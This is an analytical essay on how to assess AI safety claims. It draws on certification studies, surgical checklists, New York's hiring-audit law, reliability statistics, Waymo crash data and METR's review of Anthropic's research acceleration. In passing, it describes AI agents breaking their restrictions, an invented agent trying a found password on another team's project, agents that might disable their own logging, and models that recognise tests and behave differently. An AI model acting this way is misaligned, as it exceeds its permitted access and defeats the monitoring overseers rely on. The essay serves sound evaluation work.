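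### Certificates and selection effects

Suppose 100 well-run hospitals each lose 8% of their seriously ill patients, and 100 badly run hospitals of the same size lose 12%. Hospitals can apply for a certificate that has no effect on care. Qualifying takes a well-run hospital little extra work, so 80 of the well-run hospitals get certified, along with 20 of the badly run ones. Mortality is then 8.8% at certified hospitals and 11.2% at the rest, even though certification prevented no deaths.

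A patient should still choose a certified hospital. But if the government required every hospital to get the certificate, just as many people would die, and patients could no longer use it to tell which hospitals are safer.

Studies have to separate this selection effect from any benefit of the procedures. ISO 9001 is a quality management standard that works much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

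Matching companies in this way removes only the differences that researchers can observe. A company with ambitious managers might seek a certificate to win bigger customers, and might have grown without it. The result for injuries is also ambiguous, since adopters may have prevented mostly minor injuries or reported fewer. ISO 9001 is about consistent products and services, so there may be little reason to expect it to do much for workers' safety.

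Hospital accreditation is a closer comparison because its purpose includes protecting patients. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) used the records of more than 4 million patients aged 65 or over at 4,400 hospitals. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at hospitals that state agencies had inspected instead. The difference didn't meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. For six types of surgery, both groups had a death rate of 2.4%. Accredited hospitals had somewhat fewer readmissions for the medical conditions.

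State agencies had inspected the comparison hospitals too, so Lam and colleagues were comparing two kinds of outside check and could not show how either group of hospitals would have done without any.

The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* is more favourable. Of the 24 studies of patient outcomes it covers, 15 reported positive effects, 5 found no effect, and none found that accreditation did harm overall. But the comparisons that found lower mortality came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. In some of these comparisons, hospitals that complied with more of the standards had lower mortality than hospitals that complied with fewer. That could be because the procedures worked or because good hospitals found it easier to comply.

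*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a Korean study, reports that heart attack patients were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days at accredited hospitals, even though those hospitals seemed to receive sicker patients. Readmissions were not fewer, however, and stays were not shorter. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, also from Korea, reports that deaths within 30 days from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals were accredited. It compares each hospital with itself, so permanent differences between hospitals can't explain the fall. But treatment for both conditions may have been improving anyway, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate that trend from the effect of accreditation.

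The second study also found lower mortality at hospitals that met the criteria for patient care, which cover treatment, tests and surgery. These steps bear closely on the causes of death, so I expect any benefit from procedures to be largest there.

### Surgical checklists

A checklist is one of the simplest procedures, yet two large studies of surgical checklists reached different results. Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Staff had to stop at set moments to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals for three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

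| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The 95% confidence interval for the Ontario result runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A worthwhile benefit from checklists is still possible, but the result rules out anything like the halving in the first study.

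One explanation is that the checklist changed what staff did in only one of the studies. Haynes and colleagues had local teams train the staff and measured whether staff carried out six basic safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist, and hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*, that the checklist had probably failed because many teams weren't really using it.

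Leape may well be right that staff did not use the checklist properly, but the same explanation could be given for any procedure that fails to improve results. Someone would have to watch operations to check it. Whether or not he is right, Ontario's records showed near-perfect compliance with little or no improvement in survival, so for an assessor, a record of compliance is not enough to show that outcomes improved.

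### Random inspections in California

Random assignment is the best way to remove selection effects. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%.

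This is much stronger evidence of causation than the ISO 9001 study, which two of the same researchers had carried out in the same state. But the intervention was an inspection, which combines a trained outsider, a look at the machinery and the power to impose fines. The study can't separate the effects of these, and it gives no reason to think that a complete set of safety documents would have had the same effect without the inspector.

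### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that play a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. Employers who use one must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{the group's selection rate}}{\text{the highest selection rate of any group}}$$

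If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a lower ratio as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could post a ratio of 0.4 every year and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws would apply. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

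*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. About 95% of the employers had no audit that the students could find, but this doesn't show that those employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether it relies on a tool enough for the law to apply, so two employers with identical software may have different duties. A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, believes it is exempt, or did the audit and decided to hide it.

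Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

The audits that employers did post looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason to keep it private, because the maximum fine for doing so was $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost far more.

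In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that missing demographic data could hide violations of the 0.8 rule. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. It also selects 60 of 200 applicants who didn't state their sex. In the worst case, those 60 were all men and the other 140 were all women. The selection rates would then be 57% for men and 33% for women, a ratio of 0.59, but an audit that left out those 200 applicants would correctly calculate 0.9 from the remaining data.

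The state comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law. City officials had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city officials had an "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and access to the city's technology office, but they didn't use the workbook or consult the office.

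Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The potential violations therefore occurred among employers that had made a visible effort, and the exercise did not examine employers that had posted nothing.

The city responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by November 2026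 the department was stepping up enforcement under a new commissioner, with AI-driven decisions among its targets.

This evidence leaves open whether bias audits reduce bias. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Researchers have no way under the law to identify who should have complied, so it is nearly impossible to find out whether compliance helps.

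### Why the results differ

Procedures seem to help most when they change what people do at the moment of danger. Checking a patient's identity before surgery can prevent an operation on the wrong person, but a signature the next morning comes too late. Having an expert committee isn't enough on its own. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that had a standing AI committee and specialists in AI governance, yet nearly signed a contract forbidding it to test the AI product it was buying. The school got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations.

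Surprise also matters, as it does in drills. The comptroller's test calls worked well because the people who answered had no reason to treat them differently from real complaints. An AI assessor could similarly report a fake safety concern through a developer's official channel and record who acts on it.

Finally, a measure tends to become less reliable once people have something to gain from it, which is often called Goodhart's law. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found biased official readings in places where local politicians could influence the location of the monitors. Placement could bias the readings even if each monitor accurately measured the air around it.

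Local Law 144's measure for tools that score candidates allows similar problems. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A tool that put half the men and half the women above the median would have a perfect impact ratio of 1, even if the employer interviewed only the top 5% and nearly all of them were men.

Good ideas for auditing AI developers could be gamed in the same way. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which a company's safety framework stopped or changed a release. This is a sensible test today, but if regulators started to reward such cases, a developer could delay a few minor releases by a day and record each delay as a success.

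Better qualifications for auditors may not solve this. Some of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that certification would make auditors' work consistent enough to improve it.

### What a complete file can support

A complete file can establish a claim about procedure if the assessor has reason to trust the documents. As evidence that the system itself is safe, it is weak, and a gap in the file may be more informative than its completeness. Suppose half of all developers are safe, and that 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones can produce a complete file. A complete file raises the probability that a developer is safe from 50% to only 54%. An incomplete one lowers it to 20%. (As New York discovered, a gap counts only if the assessor knows that the missing step was required.)

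An assessor should give more weight to a step that acts directly on the hazard, particularly if an outsider has seen staff carry it out in an unannounced check. Otherwise, even perfect documentation should count as only weak evidence that a model won't help a beginner make a biological weapon.

Evidence from AI developers could change this judgement. Ho and colleagues want randomised trials to become part of evaluating AI systems. A developer could also use them to evaluate its own procedures, since it may run thousands of jobs in which AI agents do research. Comparing companies won't provide much evidence, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they differ in too many ways.

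For example, OpenAI already requires each of these jobs to link to an approved safety case. It could randomly choose half of the jobs for an additional review by someone who looks for flaws in the safety case, then compare how often agents in the two groups break out of their restrictions. If managers chose the jobs instead, they would send their riskiest ones, which would make the reviews look harmful. The people counting the violations shouldn't know which jobs had the extra review.

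If violations occurred in 2% of ordinary jobs and the review halved that rate, the company would need about 2,300 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A clear reduction would justify treating a completed review as evidence of safety, at least against the kinds of violation the company can detect. If a trial several times that size found no reduction, assessors should stop giving developers credit for the review.

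## What a clean operating record can prove

A trial of extra safety-case reviews is feasible because agents break their restrictions often enough for someone to count the violations. When a failure is rarer and more serious, a company may only be able to report that its agents have done many tasks and that nobody has seen the failure yet. How much this proves depends on the number of tasks and on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for AI.

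### The limit after zero failures

Suppose an AI agent has a fixed probability $p$ of destroying customer data on each task, and the tasks are independent. The probability that it completes $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. An assessor can rule out any value of $p$ so high that a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

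$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3.

After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A company that runs a million tasks a day could therefore still have up to about 300 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, it needs about three million tasks without a failure. If one task fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total, with no second failure.

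*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% confidence level means a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Among 100 agents that each fail 3 times in 10,000 tasks, about five would complete 10,000 tasks without a failure, and the makers of those five would be the ones to advertise their records.

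### Targets that testing cannot reach

Some safety-critical software must fail less than once in a billion hours on average, a requirement discussed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

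In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered the obvious ways to avoid needing so much testing and found that none worked. One was to track how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend, but this also needed far too much testing.

Another approach was to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version could catch the other's mistakes. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail at once only once in 10 billion hours. But two teams may find the same part of the problem difficult and make the same mistake. To confirm by testing that joint failures are that rare, engineers would have to run the pair for as long as they would have to run a single program to show the same failure rate. The company with the database agent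 had the same difficulty when it multiplied the failure rates of its three safeguards.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that the obstacle is more often demonstrating very high reliability than achieving it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems, even though its guidance says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

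AI developers rarely state a target of one in a billion, but they can need something similar. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its agents have no more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. It would need about 300 years without a catastrophe at the same volume of work. Running more tasks a day wouldn't shorten this, because each extra task is another chance of a catastrophe. The company could run the extra tasks in a closed test environment, but then the model might recognise the test and behave differently.

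### Adding evidence about design and process

To estimate how likely a system is to be safe using Bayesian inference, an assessor needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the assessor sees the record. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the record has no failures. If an assessor treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 10,000 clean tasks leave only about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. An assessor who thinks low rates are more likely will get a higher figure from the same record.

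Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a single statement of prior belief, such as "I'm 90% confident that this agent fails no more than once in ten million tasks." Few people can defend a complete prior, but they may be able to defend a statement like this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the method, which uses the least favourable of all the priors that fit the statement.

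Let $\theta$ be the assessor's starting confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. In the least favourable case, a good system fails at exactly the rate $\varepsilon$, and a bad one fails at a rate just above $b$, where it is hardest to expose. After $n$ clean tasks, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than $b$ is at least

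$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The table takes $\varepsilon$ as one in ten million and $b$ as one in a million.

| Starting confidence | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.27 million |
| 54% | 3.08 million |
| 75% | 2.05 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

In the 90% row, a good system would have a 92% chance of completing 830,000 tasks without a failure, and a bad one would have a 44% chance. This difference is just enough to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

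Evidence about design and process can complement an operating record by raising an assessor's starting confidence, so that fewer clean tasks are needed. A complete file that most unsafe developers can also produce might raise that confidence only from 50% to 54%, which reduces the number of tasks needed by 6%. Suppose instead that the system faces a harder check, such as a week of attacks by an outside engineer, which 90% of safe systems and only 10% of unsafe ones would survive. Passing it raises the confidence from 50% to 90% and reduces the number of tasks needed by about three-quarters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that high prior confidence could reduce the test driving a self-driving car needs to a feasible amount.

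The method is conservative about everything except the assessor's starting confidence. If that should have been 50% instead of 90%, then 830,000 clean tasks justify a confidence of only 68%. The last row of the table is worrying because an assessor who starts out confident enough could skip the evidence altogether, as the people who thought the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" would have felt entitled to do. Assessors can guard against this by looking at how earlier systems that passed the same checks turned out, but frontier developers have released few systems to compare.

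### Four assumptions that AI can break

The rule of three requires independent tasks. Suppose the 10,000 clean tasks came from 100 customers, each of whom gave the agent nearly the same job 100 times. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given job, the company has only 100 independent results. The limit is then about 3%, a hundred times as high as before.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one failure makes the next more or less likely. The method uses the number of failures and the number that came directly after another failure. Both are zero in a clean record, so an assessor has to judge whether failures would cluster from how the system works. Clustered failures are a realistic worry because OpenAI's agents shared what they found during the Hugging Face breach.

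The work people give an agent also changes. Suppose the agent can destroy customer data only when it has access to a live database, and 1% of the 10,000 tasks gave it that access. The company has then observed only 100 relevant tasks, and the upper limit on the failure rate for those is about 3%. While the mix of tasks stays the same, the overall limit is still 3 in 10,000. If a new feature raises the share of database tasks to 20%, the overall limit rises to 60 in 10,000.

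A clean record from ordinary use may accurately describe how a system behaves for ordinary users, but it puts no limit on how often an attacker would succeed, because attackers search for inputs that make the system fail. If one phrase in ten million gets past a filter, ordinary users could send millions of requests before anyone typed it. Once an attacker finds the phrase and posts it online, everyone who copies it gets past the filter.

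Finally, an operating record includes only the failures that someone noticed. If a company's monitors detect a fraction $d$ of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ apparently clean tasks rises to about $3/(dn)$. A company can estimate $d$ by planting harmless violations. If its monitors catch only 10 of 100, the limit after 10,000 tasks is 3 in 1,000. Even this limit may be too low, because planted violations are probably easier to spot than ones a model tries to hide, and companies sometimes discover failures only when another company's incident prompts them to search.

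### What survives an update

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the version of the system that did the tasks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires developers to test the same software version that their reliability claim covers. A company whose agents do 30,000 tasks a day needs 100 days to collect three million clean ones. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release every 110 days. At that pace, the company could claim a failure rate below one in a million for about ten days before the next model arrived. After the new model's first day of clean tasks, the limit would be one in 10,000.

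Discarding the old record entirely may be too strict. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying over evidence from before a change if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. Suppose an assessor was 95% confident that the old model failed at most once in ten million tasks, and is 80% confident that the new one is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 75% confident that the new model fails no more often than that, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 5% plus 20%. By the table above, the company needs about 2 million new clean tasks, which takes 68 days. If the assessor had started at 50% confidence, the company would need 109 days' worth.

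The 80% figure needs its own evidence. A programmer who changes one routine in an aircraft's software can often show that other routines don't depend on it. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so an AI developer can't point to a part of the model that stayed the same. But the developer can run the old tasks on the new model and compare the results.

Some of the record may concern safeguards outside the model. If the database agent has no password for the backups, a new model won't have one either, so years of evidence about the password system remain useful. Evidence about the command filter is less useful after a model change, because the new model might write kinds of commands the filter has never handled.

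A developer can also limit the harm a new version does while its record is short. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages as safe operation improves the conservative forecast. An AI company could start by giving a new model 1% of its tasks. This makes sense when each failure does limited damage, but if a single failure would be catastrophic, the company needs a strong argument that the model is safe before the first stage.

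### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because human drivers provide a benchmark and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

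Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the required distance, but at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed them. This death counts even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human benchmark also includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

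Crashes in general are much easier to study. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into 11 types, and Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers for any of them. The company applies the same methods to newer data and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

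The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group independent of Waymo, used a different method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 200 over the same distance, so the driverless rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

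Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers in the comparison would have had only about 1.1 over that distance. At the human rate, there would be no fatal crashes over that distance about one time in three, just by luck. So the record is strong evidence about ordinary crashes but very weak evidence about fatal ones. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised the problem of catastrophic crashes and objected that the cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped.

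Bishop (2016) replied to the RAND calculation in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* He argued that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from killing anyone and driverless cars will still have them. On his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough to show that the crash rate was no worse than a human driver's.

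Bishop's argument works if about the same share of crashes is fatal for both kinds of driver. Waymo's figures for serious injuries support it to some extent, although nearly half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. But a new kind of failure could change that share, and Waymo's millions of safe miles on city streets were poor evidence about one such failure, a car stopped on a freeway. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain, and the result could easily have been worse.

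The connection between minor and severe failures is probably even weaker for AI agents than for cars. A minor car crash and a fatal one may differ only in speed, but an agent that saves a file under the wrong name and an agent that attacks a network are doing different things for different reasons. A low rate of misnamed files is therefore little evidence about the risk of an attack.

Waymo also faces the update problem. It combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each, so the total describes a series of systems instead of the one now on the road. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using its safety framework and safety case rather than this total, and then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. An AI developer could keep a similar record. If several models approved through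 the same process had clean records, an assessor would have better grounds for their initial confidence in the next model approved that way.

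## Why the same record gets different verdicts

Two assessors can accept every number in a record and still reach opposite verdicts. One may have made a mistake, but they may also have judged different claims or disagreed about which wrong verdict would be worse. More testing can settle only some of these disagreements.

### One record and four verdicts

Take an invented example. A company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent may read and change the code of one assigned project at a time, and nothing else. The company claims that "the agent stays within its authorised scope" and provides this record:

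- documents for 38 of the 40 controls that its own policy requires
- logs of 10,000 tasks with no known serious violation, 4,000 of them since the company updated the model
- 500 test scenarios, in which the agent went outside its scope 5 times
- one near miss, in which the agent found a password in a file and tried to open another team's project with it, but the password had expired

An auditor would probably give a qualified opinion. Suppose the missing documents are the minutes of a training session and the latest review of the agent's permissions. The minutes are unlikely to affect anyone's decision, but the permissions review is how the company would notice that the agent can open things it shouldn't. If a sample of tasks matched the logs, the auditor might accept the claim for the period covered, while noting as an exception that the company couldn't show it had reviewed the permissions.

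A safety engineer would probably not accept the argument as it stands. The agent tried to get into another team's project, and it failed because the password happened to be out of date. No safeguard the company had designed for this purpose stopped it. The 10,000 uneventful tasks don't support the argument much until the company can identify which safeguard keeps the agent within its scope and has tried to defeat that safeguard.

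A measurement researcher would probably not give a verdict on the claim as worded. The agent broke its limits in 1% of the test scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. The 4,000 clean tasks since the update put the rate of serious violations below about 0.08%. The figures may differ because the scenarios are more tempting than real work, because the testers counted minor violations that the logs ignore, or because the company's monitors are missing violations. The researcher would want to know which explanation is right before using either figure.

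An incident investigator or security tester would probably reject the claim because the agent left its scope five times in testing and tried to break into another project in real use. They would also ask how the company discovered the near miss. If an engineer found it by accident, someone should search the other 9,999 logs for similar attempts.

### Which claim, and about what

The company's claim has at least three readings: that the agent never tries to leave its scope, that it never succeeds, or that it rarely succeeds in ordinary work. The near miss refutes the first reading but not the second. The test violations refute the second if behaviour in tests counts. Nothing in the record refutes the third. So the investigator who rejects the claim and the auditor who mostly accepts it may agree about everything the agent did but read the claim differently.

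If the company had claimed only that "the logs show no serious violation in 4,000 tasks since the update", all four assessors could probably have accepted it after checking the logs. But the engineer would point out that this gives little reason to trust the agent next month. Careful wording prevents accidental disagreements, but it can also leave out the claim that people wanted checked.

Assessors may also be judging different things. In the near miss, the model tried to get into a project it had no reason to open. The system, meaning the model with its permissions and other safeguards, blocked the attempt. The company had left a password where the agent could read it. One assessor could therefore fail the model, pass the system and have doubts about the company, all over the same event. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and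 treats the result as a verdict on the whole organisation's risk. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under that rule, a finding about the first 6,000 tasks might have lapsed on the day of the update.

### Burden of proof, materiality and gaps

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the verdict depends on who has to prove what. An engineer usually expects the developer to show that a system is safe. A manager with a launch date may expect the critics to show that it is dangerous. Both can find the invented record inconclusive and conclude that they were right.

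In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic's judgement had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected only to the support for the conclusion, which could still be true. Someone who thinks Anthropic has to prove that the risk is low would therefore say it had failed, while someone who thinks critics have to prove that the risk is high could accept METR's objection in full and carry on as before.

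Assessors can also disagree about which violations matter. Suppose that in four of the five test violations, the agent read a file in a neighbouring project, and in the fifth it changed one. The company may regard the reading as harmless, but a customer whose trade secrets are in that project would not. Since materiality depends on who will read the report, two auditors writing for different readers could give different opinions while both follow the rules.

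Assessors can reach different verdicts when evidence is missing, because there are several defensible ways to count it. Suppose the logging software had been off during another 200 tasks. An assessor who assumes those tasks went like the rest will hardly change the estimate. One who assumes the worst must allow for 200 violations in 10,200 tasks, or about 2%. The choice between these assumptions should depend on why the logs are missing. If a full disk stopped the logging, the gap would have nothing to do with what the agent was doing. But an agent that can switch off its own logging is most likely to have done so at the moments the assessor cares about.

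### The cost of each error

Two assessors can agree about all of this, and both think there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, but still disagree about whether to approve the agent.

Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is false. Let $C_{\text{approve}}$ be the cost of wrongly approving the agent, and $C_{\text{refuse}}$ the cost of wrongly refusing it. In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing. Approval then has an expected cost of $q \times C_{\text{approve}}$, and refusal has an expected cost of $(1-q) \times C_{\text{refuse}}$. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

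$$q > \frac{C_{\text{refuse}}}{C_{\text{refuse}} + C_{\text{approve}}}$$

If the neighbouring projects contain nothing valuable, a violation might do about as much harm as a needless delay. The threshold for refusing the agent is then 50%, so a 5% doubt is no reason to refuse. If one of those projects controls customers' payments, wrongly approving the agent might do 99 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it. The threshold falls to 1%, and the same 5% doubt is enough to refuse. If a needless delay counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 4.95 units for approval and 0.95 for refusal.

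At 5% doubt, the decision flips when wrongly approving is 19 times as harmful as wrongly refusing. A fixed rule such as "approve when you are 95% sure" therefore implies that ratio. The rule may be far too strict for an agent that corrects spelling and far too lenient for one that could cause a disaster.

If two people share a 5% doubt but disagree about how bad a wrong decision would be, arguing about the logs won't settle their disagreement. New evidence would lead them to the same verdict only if it moved their doubt below the stricter person's threshold or above the more lenient person's. If they agree about how bad a wrong decision would be, but one has a 5% doubt and the other a 60% doubt, they should reexamine the evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an assessor reports only "approved" or "refused".

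The formula is hard to apply because nobody can reliably put a value on the worst outcomes, and because a delay often harms the developer while an accident harms outsiders. Assessors also face consequences of their own, since they may lose a client if they wrongly refuse approval or be sued if they wrongly grant it, and these may not match the harm each error does to the public.

There are usually more than two choices. The company could limit the harm from a wrong approval by letting the agent work only on projects with nothing valuable nearby. It could also search files for passwords, which would take only a week and might remove much of the doubt.

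### METR's study of research at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, for example, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI, dangerous abilities could appear faster than safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, therefore includes a threshold for automated research.

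*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings the progress that used to take two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The doubling can be one that Anthropic has observed or one that it expects.

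METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. Its report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a separate estimate from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

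Both ranges include 2, so neither shows whether the pace has doubled. Someone who wants proof that Anthropic has crossed the threshold will find the evidence insufficient, as will someone who wants proof that it hasn't.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

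METR said its overall estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If a more normal baseline would have been 20% faster, for example, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The estimate could also be too low if further automation is already speeding up progress again. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team had some internal disagreements, although its members had access to much the same evidence.

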